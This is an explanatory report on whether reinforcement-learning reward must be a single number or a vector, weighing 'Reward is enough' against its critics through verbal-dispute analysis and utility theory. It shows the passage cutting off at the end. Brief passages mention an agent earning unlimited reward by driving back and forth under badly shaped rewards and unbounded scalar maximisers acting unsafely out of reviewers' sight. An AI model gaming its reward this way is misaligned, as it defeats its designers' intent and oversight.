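# Scalar or vector reward: how much of the dispute is verbal?

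## What the two sides claim, and how to tell a verbal dispute from a real one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal. Researchers call the system the agent, everything outside it the environment, and the signal the reward. In 2021 four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, and they took reward to be a single number. Twelve other researchers replied that a single number is not enough, and that agents need a list of numbers, one for each thing that matters. The two groups do contradict each other in places, but they also use several of the same words for different things, so it takes some work to find out how much they really disagree.

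### Agents, rewards and returns

At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then produces the next observation and a reward. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions. The state is the agent's situation at a given step, and the policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the reward the agent receives.

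The goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, three consecutive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3. Since most environments involve chance, the usual target is the expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

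A scalar reward is one number per step. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess, received 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A vector reward is a list of numbers per step, one for each objective. A kitchen robot might receive three numbers, for plates cleaned, energy used and breakages, with the last two counted as negative. If it cleans three plates, uses one unit of energy and breaks nothing in a step, its reward is (3, −1, 0).

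The robot will eventually have to trade one component against another, and the vector alone does not determine which trade to make. The most common solution is a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 10, the step above is worth 3 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. A step of (4, −1, −1), with one more plate cleaned and one broken, is worth 4 − 0.5 − 10 = −6.5. A weighted sum is one kind of utility function, which is any function that ranks outcomes, or vectors of returns, by preference by giving each one a number. There are many other kinds. For instance, a designer could rate a run by its worst component, and no fixed weights reproduce that rating.

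### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives. If this is true, then for any goal there is some reward such that pursuing the goal means maximising that reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it.

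In the journal article *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, defend a different hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that acts to keep its hunger down needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover the ones it buried, and some social cunning to mislead thieves. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. In a footnote, they warn against confusing this with Sutton's hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent every goal, while theirs concerns the abilities that arise in pursuit of any one goal. They claim that perception, language and other abilities will arise even when the reward is for something else, which is a stronger claim than that one can induce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour.

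They also conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice develop general intelligence if placed in complex environments, though they don't guarantee how much experience that would take. Their evidence is AlphaZero, agents that learned Atari video games, and robots that learned to grip objects, and they grant that all these settings are far narrower than the natural world. Go also has one clear objective. AlphaZero therefore learned many skills from one number in a task where one number was plainly the right description, which makes it weak evidence about tasks where that description is in doubt.

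The word "scalar" comes from Silver and colleagues' definition of reward, not from the wording of the hypothesis. They describe a reward as a "special scalar observation" that measures progress towards a goal at each step, and add that one such signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a taste or distaste for risk. The kitchen robot's weights are an example of combining objectives, and discounting is a way to trade sooner against later. To see how a single number can represent an attitude to risk, suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route that delivers 50 parcels, or a risky one that delivers 0 or 100 with equal chance. Both routes average 50 parcels. If the reward is the square root of the number delivered, the safe route gives a reward of about 7.07 and the risky one averages 5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the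 safe route. If the reward is the square of the number delivered, the figures are 2,500 and 5,000, and the same agent takes the risky route.

Later in the article they class multi-objective learning as one of the special formulations that researchers adopt for particular cases. They argue that a solution to the general problem also covers the special ones, whereas a solution to a special problem does not usually generalise. Much of the reply responds to this argument.

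### The reply

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues instead that the vector problem is the general one and the scalar problem a special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Both sides have a point, but they mean different things by "general". In this paper, the more general problem is the one that allows more kinds of signal. For the scalar side, it is the one that remains when the objective is fully stated, and many vector problems do become scalar problems once somebody fixes how to rank the vectors.

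Their main case consists of five theses, which they present together under the one title:

1. Some preferences have no scalar form. A weighted sum will miss certain compromises whatever the weights, and no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on one aim outranks every gain on another, much as the first letter of a word outranks the rest in a dictionary.
2. Vectors adapt better. An agent that sees each component separately can pursue today's goal and meanwhile learn how to act under other priorities. If the priorities change, it can switch almost at once.
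3. Animals have many objectives. Evolution may select for reproductive fitness alone, but the animal itself responds to hunger, thirst, pain and company, and the authors find no brain signal that could plausibly unite them.
4. Vectors are easier to specify. It will typically be simpler to write down several rewards than to design one that captures every factor of interest.
5. Scalar maximisers are less safe. An agent that maximises one number without limit may act in dangerous or unethical ways, and people who review its conduct cannot see which trade-off it made.

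These five claims are of different kinds: the first is mathematical, the third is biological, and the other three concern what happens when people build agents. A reader could accept any one of them and reject the other four. Vamplew and colleagues also accept parts of the original article. They agree that scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and the use of language, but they don't think it can produce language in its full human complexity.

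### Whether the number exists, and whether anyone can write it down

Two questions run through the whole exchange, and much of the confusion comes from answering one with an argument about the other.

The representation claim is that a given set of preferences can be expressed as maximising the expected value of one number, whether or not anyone can write that number down or learn it. This can be true of one person's preferences and false of another's, and the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states the conditions under which it holds. The specification claim is that designers can write down or learn that number well enough to train an agent on it. Whether they can may depend on the task, the budget and the state of the art.

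Neither claim implies the other. Bowling and colleagues give a construction that shows how a scalar reward can exist even if nobody can supply it. Suppose a utility function rates every possible history, and the reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the rating. If the rating starts at 0 and is 2 after one step, 5 after two and 4 after three, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1. They add up to 4, the utility of the whole history. The sum always matches because the intermediate ratings cancel. But the reward at each step depends on everything that went before, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who hands out the rewards, may be unable to compute it.

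The opposite failure is more familiar. A reward of +1 for every round pebble collected, an example from Silver's group, takes one line to write but represents almost nobody's preferences.

The two groups concentrate on different questions. Silver and colleagues argue mostly about representation, and they claim only that one number can represent "a wide variety" of goals, not all of them. On specification, they remark that human feedback could convey goals that people recognise only when they see them, and that the emergence of intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. That robustness is much more reassuring to someone who wants intelligence of some kind than to someone who wants a particular goal served. Vamplew and colleagues point out that even if intelligent behaviour can arise from a single scalar reward, it does not follow that anyone can feasibly design that reward.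 They count this among the reasons why scalar reward is not enough, but a defender of the original hypothesis can accept the point without abandoning any part of the hypothesis.

### Reward, scalar, goal, enough

In the original article, "reward" is part of the problem statement and comes from the environment, which includes everything outside the decision-maker, even the agent's own body. In the biological part of the reply, rewards are signals and drives within the animal, such as the taste of salt, the relief of thirst and the company of offspring. An animal could have dozens of these whether or not an outside theorist could correctly describe its behaviour as maximising one quantity, so counting them does not settle whether such a description is correct. Bowling and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in Sutton's phrase about a "received" signal. The agent might compute the reward from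 its own observations, which would make the goals its own, or an observer might supply it, which would make them a designer's goals.

"Scalar" can mean any single number, however it is computed, or only a sum of objectives with fixed weights. The kitchen robot's worst-component rating is scalar in the wide sense but not the narrow one. When Vamplew's group argue that a linear weighting misses some solutions, they are objecting to scalar reward in the narrow sense. Their point about lexicographic orderings is broader, since it would rule out every function that returns a real number. Silver's group suggest the narrow sense when they mention weighted combinations, but the risk attitudes they mention in the same sentence require a wider one, since the square root of a parcel count, for example, is not a weighted sum.

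Specialists have complained that "goal" is used in two senses. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that the textbook sense is the maximisation of return, but that the same textbook also uses the word for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. If "goal" means the maximisation of return, the reward hypothesis is close to a tautology.

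Even within the ordinary sense, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goal" means. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows this. If a goal is a desired way of behaving, given as a fixed policy that names one action for each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, because a reward of +1 for taking the named action and −1 for any other expresses the goal. If a goal is a set of rational preferences over what happens, cumulative reward may fail to express it unless the preferences meet an extra condition beyond the usual ones. Two researchers could therefore disagree about Sutton's sentence while agreeing on every theorem. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that the verdict depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

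The word "enough" causes the most confusion, perhaps because it is in both titles. Silver's group mean that reward is enough to drive behaviour that exhibits the abilities of intelligence. Vamplew's group sometimes mean that too, but they also write of "ethical and societal reasons why scalar rewards are not enough", where the word has to mean enough for a machine that people should want to build. Scalar reward could be enough in the first sense but not in the second. The original argument also relies on a rich environment and a capable learner, so "enough" there does not mean that reward is the only ingredient. Course slides on the article, McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, offer an alternative slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough". Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), went further and called the original claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless".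 That seems too harsh, because the claim has at least one clear reading. On that reading, it would count against the claim if a sufficiently capable maximiser of a simple reward failed to develop perception or memory in a world that demanded them.

### A test for verbal disputes

Philosophers have a method for resolving disputes like this one. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but never from its front to its side to its back. Everyone accepts both facts, so they disagree only about what "go round" means.

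Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the two people disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. The definition applies to a particular pair of people with particular background beliefs, so the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair and a factual dispute between another.

Since people are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, he proposes a test that doesn't require a definition, called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the suspect word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about without those words. This disagreement must also be part of the original one, which means roughly that if the parties came to agree on whether the new sentence is true, they would, if reasonable, also come to agree on the old one. If they can't find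 such a sentence, the original dispute was verbal. If they find one, and their disagreement over it is not itself verbal, the original dispute had substance.

Suppose a train due at 9:00 arrives at 9:04. Ana says it was late, and Ben, who works for the railway, says it was not. To test whether their dispute is verbal, we can bar them from using "late", "delayed", "punctual" and "on time". Ana now says that the train arrived four minutes after the time in the timetable, and Ben agrees. Ben says that it arrived within the railway's five-minute margin, and Ana agrees. Neither can produce a sentence that the other rejects, so the dispute was verbal. It might still be worth having. If the ticket promises a refund for late trains, the meaning of "late" decides whether passengers get one, and Chalmers makes the same point about laws and contracts. In that case Ana and Ben would be arguing about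 what the ticket promises, while still agreeing about when the train arrived.

Now suppose that nobody looked at the station clock, and that Ana believes the train arrived at 9:08 and Ben believes it arrived at 9:04. With "late" banned, they still disagree about whether the train came in after 9:05, which is a real dispute that a camera on the platform could settle. If the camera shows 9:08, both will call the train late, but if it shows 9:04, they will agree about the arrival time and still disagree about the word. Their dispute was partly verbal, and evidence could settle only the part about the facts. Chalmers thinks that many philosophical disputes are mixed in this way.

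When the dispute is over what some X really is, he recommends a variant, which he calls the subscript gambit. He replaces the word with two new ones, X₁ and X₂, each with one party's meaning, and asks whether the parties still disagree about X₁ or about X₂. The method may fail for words so basic that, once they are banned, no other words can express the disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would prevent people from stating a moral dispute but would not show that the dispute was merely verbal. He expects such cases to be rare. The general theory of verbal disputes is also unsettled, and Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, finds problems with the existing accounts and proposes another. Here the test only needs to be a good way of finding out what people disagree about, which does not depend on the exact definition.

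Chalmers takes his examples from debates over free will, justification and physicalism. Neither Silver's group nor Vamplew's applies his test to their own dispute, so this report does. The disputed sentence in the titles is that scalar reward is enough, and "enough" can be read in two ways. Scalar reward is enough₁ if an agent that maximised one number per step, in a rich environment, would come to show the abilities that people associate with intelligence. It is enough₂ if designers could rely on one number per step to produce an agent that behaves acceptably. Silver's group assert that scalar reward is enough₁. They do not discuss whether it is enough₂, and their critics note that safety and ethics are not the article's focus. Vamplew's group argue at length that it is not enough₂, which does not contradict the claim that it is enough₁.

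A real disagreement over enough₁ remains, as the two sides' views on language show. Vamplew and colleagues observe that a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep that person's trust. They hold that such sophisticated use of language requires a desire that goes beyond achieving a particular reward, and is therefore far more likely to come from a multi-objective agent. We can ask whether they are right without using any disputed word: would an agent trained on one number learn to hold back a persuasive lie for the sake of a relationship? Silver and colleagues in effect answer yes. In their example, an agent that needs food may build long-term relationships because these help in later negotiations, so losing trust would reduce its reward. That answer looks sufficient when keeping trust benefits the agent within its horizon, and the reply by Vamplew and colleagues offers no argument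 against it. But it doesn't cover trust that never benefits the agent later, unless someone has already included the value of trust in the number.

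## A taxi with three aims: what the representation theorem proves

Bowling and colleagues describe a case that seems to count against the representation claim, which makes it a good test. An autonomous taxi carries passengers between an airport and a university, and its designers want it to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Bowling and colleagues ask whether one number can capture the trade-offs among the three, but move on to other examples without working out the answer. One number can capture them if the designers' preferences meet four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

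### When every outcome is certain

Suppose first that the designers know exactly how each run will turn out, so they only have to rank histories. Completeness and transitivity are then enough. Completeness means that for any two histories, the designers find one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if they find x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, they also find x at least as good as z.

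If the outcomes can be put in a list, even an endless one, these two conditions guarantee that we can give each outcome a number so that the numbers reproduce the ranking. We list the outcomes in any order and give the first a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. An outcome's number is the total weight of all the outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is strictly better than y, transitivity ensures that every outcome counted for y is also counted for x. The total for x also includes x's own weight, which the total for y does not, so x gets the higher number. If x and y are equally good, the same outcomes are counted for both, so their numbers are equal.

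If the taxi's list is collision, late arrival, punctual arrival, the three outcomes get ½, ¾ and ⅞. Bowling and colleagues assume a finite set of observations and actions and consider only histories of finite length, so their histories can also be put in a list. For listable outcomes that occur with certainty, "complete, consistent preferences" are enough to guarantee a scalar form.

Even without chance, assigning each outcome a single number can fail to capture a ranking if the outcomes form a continuum. If delay and energy use can take any real value, and the designers rank every reduction in delay, however tiny, above every saving of energy, no real-valued function reproduces their ranking.

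Chance is the more common difficulty, since no taxi can be sure of avoiding a collision. If we average the numbers above, a one-in-three chance of a collision, with punctual arrival otherwise, comes to ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ⅞ = ¾, the same value as arriving late. By this measure, the taxi should accept any smaller chance of a collision in order to arrive on time. The numbers put the outcomes in the right order, but the gaps between them came from an arbitrary list. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* explains, knowing that x is better than y and y better than z does not tell us whether y is better than an even chance of x or z. The designers therefore have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

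### Four conditions and a theorem

Decision theorists call a gamble over outcomes a lottery. If A and B are lotteries, pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A ≿ B means that the designers find A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they find the two equally good. The four conditions, usually called axioms, are as follows:

1. Completeness. For any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
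2. Transitivity. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Independence. For any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. In words, mixing the same third possibility into both options doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is some p from 0 to 1 for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. In words, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

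Completeness requires the designers to have a view on any two lotteries, though that view can be indifference. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who likes apples and bananas equally with someone who cannot compare justice and mercy.

Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms, and Bowling and colleagues note that it made people sceptical of the theorem early on. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* defends it with the example of a coin that has already landed but nobody has seen. Suppose heads means the taxi has a flat battery and the trip is off, whichever route the designers chose. Their choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so they should choose as if it landed tails.

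Continuity seems reasonable for most taxi passengers, who accept a small risk of a collision to get to the airport. It fails for anyone who thinks no gain in punctuality could justify any added risk.

The theorem states that preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. First, A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

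The converse also holds. Anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of a number meets the four conditions, so preferences that break any of them cannot be represented by such a number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which develops a theory for objectives in strict order of priority, accordingly describes the theorem as identifying the settings in which maximising expected scalar utility is the right method. The theorem does not show that every goal belongs to such a setting.

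The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If u represents the preferences, so does a + b·u for any positive b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that a reward of 7 means nothing until we connect it to a preference. They compare rewards to the words of a sentence and preferences to its meaning, so two utility functions with very different numbers can mean the same thing. This helps with the worry that one number must lose the nuance of three aims. A run's utility only shows where the run stands among the alternatives, and the designers can use as much nuance as they like in deciding that. It doesn't measure something that safety, punctuality and energy have in common.

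### Building the number by hand

The proof of the theorem constructs the utility function from break-even gambles, and the designers can follow the same steps. The figures here are invented. The designers set the utility of a collision at 0 and that of a punctual arrival with normal energy use at 1. To place a late arrival between them, they choose between a certain late arrival and a gamble that gives the punctual arrival except for some chance of a collision. If that chance is 1 in 100, they choose the late arrival, and if it is 1 in 10 million, they choose the gamble. Suppose they are indifferent at 1 in 100,000. The gamble then has a 0.99999 probability of a punctual arrival, so the utility of a late arrival is 0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 0 = 0.99999.

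Energy use can be measured on the same scale. Suppose the designers value a punctual run with extra energy use exactly as much as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of an ordinary punctual run and a 20 per cent chance of a late one. The utility of the run with extra energy use is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99999 = 0.999998.

These decimals are hard to read, but the designers can change the scale. If they subtract 1 and multiply by 100,000, an ordinary punctual run is worth 0, a punctual run with extra energy −0.2, a late run −1 and a collision −100,000. The unit is now the penalty for one late arrival.

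The taxi can use these numbers to choose between routes that nobody asked the designers about. The motorway always gets the passenger there on time, but it uses extra energy and carries a 1 in 500,000 chance of a collision, so its expected utility is about −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. On the side streets, the taxi arrives late half the time but has half the collision risk and uses normal energy, which gives about −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6. The taxi should therefore take the motorway, despite the higher risk of a collision. If the designers find that unacceptable, they should revisit their break-even answers or consider whether they accept the four conditions.

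The designers still have to rate a late run that also used extra energy. A weighted sum would make it −1.2, but the theorem doesn't require a weighted sum. Perhaps they mind the extra energy less when the taxi was hurrying to make up lost time, and rate the run −1.1. One number then represents their preferences, even though no fixed penalties for lateness and energy add up to it.

### From utility to reward

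So far the designers have a number for each whole run, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning receives a reward at every step. The construction by Bowling and colleagues that appeared earlier, in which each reward is the change in the rating, has a compact formula. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with that step added to the end.

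Suppose the taxi starts with a rating of 0. It accelerates hard and uses extra energy, which takes the rating to −0.2. The scheduled time then passes while it is still on the road, and the rating falls to −1.1. The taxi then arrives, and the rating stays at −1.1. The three rewards are −0.2, −0.9 and 0, and they add up to −1.1, the utility of the run.

The same holds for a run of any length. Write h₀ for the empty history and hₙ for the history after n steps. The total reward is

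[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀).

The sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate ratings cancel. With u(h₀) set to 0, the total reward on every run equals the run's utility. Every policy's expected total reward therefore equals its expected utility, so both quantities rank policies the same way.

The subtraction is essential. If the designers rewarded the taxi for each kilometre it got closer to the airport but didn't penalise it for moving away, it could earn unlimited reward by driving back and forth. Abel and Ho describe the same problem with a runner who counts every improvement on the previous day's time but doesn't mind slipping back. The runner's best plan is to alternate between slower and faster days. They cite Andrew Ng and colleagues, who showed in 1999 that extra rewards for intermediate progress may change which behaviour is optimal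 unless they have the form of a difference between two ratings.

The example also shows why the reward may depend on history. The taxi lost 0.9 when the scheduled time passed at the second step. If it had driven gently until then, it would have lost 1. The right reward therefore can't be calculated without knowing how the taxi drove earlier. Unless the preferences meet a fifth condition, no reward that depends only on the latest step can represent them.

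### What the designers still have to supply

The theorem applies to preferences somebody already has, so it doesn't help designers who don't know how many late arrivals are as bad as one collision. Vamplew and colleagues use almost the same example to argue the other side. Their self-driving car has to keep down travel time, energy use and the expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. They point out that its engineers are probably neither ethicists nor legal experts, and may not bear responsibility once the car is on the road. This is a good reason to doubt that the engineers will choose the right number, but it doesn't show that there is no right number.

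Designers with settled preferences might still find it laborious to state them. If each answer halves the range in which a break-even probability could lie, twenty answers locate it to within one in a million. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for break-even points this way. When the preferences also meet the fifth condition, the work grows only a little faster than the number of possible single steps. Without that condition, the designers may have to rate whole histories, and a run of only ten steps with 20 possibilities at each step has about ten trillion of them.

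Real people also give inconsistent answers. Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that human behaviour deviates from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments showed. They reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so people can pursue a rational goal irrationally. This reply defends the theorem but helps the taxi's designers less, because answering questions about gambles is also behaviour. If the designers' answers change with the wording of the question, they may have a coherent goal that nobody can infer from what they say.

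A bounded agent may also be unable to compute a reward that depends on the complete history. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) find a similar problem in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of stating an objective. They describe some abstract ones, such as an arbitrary function from whole runs to numbers, as generally intractable to optimise. They suspect the same of the formalisms at the top of their ordering, which can express everything ranked below them.

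However, the taxi doesn't need its complete history. To know whether the penalty for lateness is 1 or 0.9, it only has to remember whether it has used extra energy. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop this idea by adding a quantity called the stock to the agent's state. The stock is essentially a running total of past rewards, and it can be a vector. A policy that depends only on the current state and the stock can then be optimal for many objectives that would otherwise require the agent's history, including many expected utilities. They tested a learning agent on small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong, where a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its initial stock. These settings are simple, but the results show that an agent can sometimes learn to pursue a history-dependent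 goal.

### Paying the agent to follow a policy

A much easier way to get a scalar reward is the one mentioned earlier, which gives the agent +1 for each action that matches a chosen policy and −1 for any other. But someone must first decide what the taxi should do in every situation, which is the problem the taxi was supposed to solve. Bowling and colleagues object that if goals are defined this way, the agent's computation just carries out or re-expresses the policy, and they think intelligence must involve more than that.

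Such a reward also gives a poor ranking of every policy except the chosen one. Suppose a trip involves 100 decisions. One taxi takes the named action 99 times and then collides at the last decision, for a total of 99 − 1 = 98. Another drives safely by a different and equally good route, and takes the named action only 40 times, for a total of 40 − 60 = −20. The reward ranks the taxi that crashed far above the one that drove safely. Subramani and colleagues distinguish between expressing an ordering of policies and only making one desired policy optimal. They prefer the first as a test of what a formalism can express, partly because training an agent to find the best policy is sometimes infeasible. They argue that in such cases an objective that ranks policies as desired is more likely to guide training well.

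The reward built from u also contains nothing that wasn't already in u, but u ranks histories, and that ranking can be specified without knowing how to bring about the good ones. In Bowling and colleagues' account, a goal makes no reference to the environment, which only determines which histories are possible. If the city closes a bridge, the utility function still ranks the runs that remain, and the taxi has to work out how to achieve a good one. Under the policy reward, the taxi would still earn reward for turning towards the bridge.

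### Which problem is the general one?

Silver and colleagues call the scalar problem the general one. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a method for vectors also works for scalars, "whereas the inverse is not true". We can follow Chalmers by dropping the word "general" and asking what each side can prove about converting one kind of problem into the other.

One can convert a scalar reward r to a vector by putting it in a list of length one and using a utility function that returns that entry unchanged. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this and on that basis call their framework, which combines a reward signal with a separate utility function, a "strict generalisation" of earlier ones.

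Converting the vector reward to a scalar takes one more step. Suppose the designers have fixed a utility function u for the total vector of a run and judge lotteries by its expected value, so their preferences meet the four conditions. If z is the running total and x is the next reward vector, they can give the agent the single number u(z + x) − u(z). These numbers telescope as before, so on every run they add up to the utility of the final total, taking the utility of the zero vector as 0.

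For the taxi, the three entries count collisions, late arrivals and uses of extra energy. On the run described earlier, the total goes from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) and then to (0, 1, 1). The utilities are 0, −0.2 and −1.1, so the scalar rewards are −0.2 and −0.9, the same as before. An agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards ranks policies in exactly the same order as an agent that applies u to the total vector.

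Each problem can therefore be converted into the other, but only if we apply the utility function to each run before averaging. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) recommend this order when people care about how each run turns out. For cases where people care about the average over many runs, they recommend averaging the vectors first and then applying the utility function. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, but with other functions, averaging first can produce preferences that violate independence, and then the problem can't be converted to a scalar one.

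The agent also needs the running total as part of its state. If we keep the state as it was and allow only rewards that depend on the latest step, vector rewards can express more than scalar ones. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof of this by Miura (2022), though they add that the extra expressiveness requires violating at least one of the five axioms. The two sides' claims are therefore compatible. The critics are right that vectors can represent more if nobody may enlarge the state, or if the preferences need not meet the four conditions. Silver's group are right that a solver for scalar problems is enough once somebody has fixed a suitable utility function and given the agent the memory it needs.

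The two forms may still differ in convenience. The 2024 paper gives the example of an agent whose utility falls once it has collected more than a set amount, and grants that designers could get the same effect by changing the reward. It favors keeping the utility function separate because an agent can then learn good policies for several amounts at once. The taxi's designers might have a similar reason to keep the vectors. If they later decide that extra energy is twice as bad as they had thought, the record (0, 0, 1) will still be accurate, but they will have to recalculate the reward of −0.2.

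## A balanced outcome that no weighted sum selects

One of Vamplew and colleagues' mathematical objections is that a weighted sum misses certain compromises whatever the weights, and they are right. A small example shows why, and that a different way of combining the objectives into a single number can recover the compromise.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mining task with two minerals and three policies. One policy sends the equipment to a site with only the first mineral, another to a site with only the second, and the third to a site with both but less to dig up overall. The owner prefers the mixed site because it at least partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. The survey gives no quantities, so suppose a season's digging returns (10, 0) tonnes at the first site, (0, 10) at the second and (4,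 4) at the mixed one.

### Why no choice of weights works

Suppose the first mineral has weight w and the second 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0 to 1. The first site then scores 10w, the second 10(1 − w), and the mixed site 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The scores of the two single-mineral sites always add up to 10, so for any w at least one of them scores 5 or more and beats the mixed site. Weights that add up to something other than 1 only rescale all three scores. As w rises from 0 to 1, the best policy switches directly from the second site to the first at w = 0.5.

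Some owners are right to reject the balanced outcome. If an owner sells the minerals on an open market, the weights are prices, and the balanced outcome's eight tonnes earn less than ten tonnes of the more expensive mineral. Roijers and colleagues give market prices as a common case where a weighted sum is appropriate. A weighted sum fails for the owner with two clients because ten tonnes for one client don't make up for the other getting none.

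The general version of the point uses the Pareto front, which is the set of options that no other option Pareto-dominates. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three sites are on the front. A fourth site that returned (3, 3) would not be, because the mixed site beats it on both minerals.

On a graph of the three returns, the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5). The mixed site lies below that line, so the front has a dent, or concave region, there. To find the best option for given weights, we can slide a ruler away from the origin at a fixed slope and pick the last point it touches. That point is never in a dent. If the mixed site returned (6, 6) instead, the front would bulge outward, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select the mixed site.

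### One number that does select it

Now suppose the agent receives a single reward at the end of the season, equal to the smaller of its two totals. That reward is 0 at the single-mineral sites and 4 at the mixed site, so an ordinary scalar learner picks the mixed site. The reward is still one number per step, and it is 0 until the last step, much like AlphaZero's. Taking the smaller of two totals is an example of nonlinear scalarisation, which means turning a vector into one number by any rule other than a weighted sum.

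The designers have to apply the rule to the season's totals, though, not to each day's output. Suppose the equipment at the mixed site brings up one tonne of one mineral on each productive day, yielding (1, 0) or (0, 1). The smaller entry is 0 every day, so a season that ends at (4, 4) scores 0 if the rule is applied daily. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) call this day-by-day method "returns of scalarised rewards". They think it suits harms that happen at once, such as a car crash, where one violent impact can cause injuries that many gentle bumps do not.

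Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that when preferences are nonlinear, scalarising in advance is "mathematically impossible within many reinforcement learning frameworks", because standard learning methods rely on adding up rewards and the scalarised rewards no longer add up to the right total. But they do if the agent is paid at the end of the season and keeps track of how much of each mineral it has. Roijers and colleagues describe this remedy, adding history to the state, in a footnote. They warn that it can enlarge the state space until the problem is intractable, which is a serious practical objection but doesn't show that scalarising in advance is impossible.

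The common argument from weighted sums therefore refutes linear scalarisation but not scalar reward. Silver's group gave weighted combinations as only one of their examples and did not claim that every trade-off is linear.

In the preprint of their reply, Vamplew and colleagues conclude directly from the concave regions that "a scalar representation of reward may not be adequate" for an agent to maximise its true utility. This generalises from one way of computing a scalar to all scalars, and the smaller-total payment is a counterexample. The journal version adds another reason for the same conclusion, which is that objectives often work on such different time scales that no one can find a meaningful trade-off among them in a single time step. This is a good objection to combining the objectives at every step, but the end-of-season payment doesn't do that.

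The journal version adds that mapping a vector to a scalar "inevitably involves a loss of information". That is true of the mine, where you can't tell from a payment of 0 which client went without. The loss would matter if the owner's preferences changed, but while they stay the same it has no effect on which site is best.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a scalar reward to express a multi-objective task, and find that most such tasks fail them. This supports the stronger conclusion only for Markov rewards, which depend on just the current state and action. The end-of-season payment depends on the totals, so it is Markov only if the state includes them. Skalse and Abate reach the same result for risk-sensitive tasks, so what Silver's group say about risk may also need a richer state than the environment first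 provides.

### A coin flip between the extremes

The same example provides a better argument against scalar reward. Suppose the agent may toss a fair coin at the start of the season and go to the first site on heads and the second on tails. Its average return is (5, 5), which is higher than (4, 4) on both minerals, but in any actual season one client still gets nothing.

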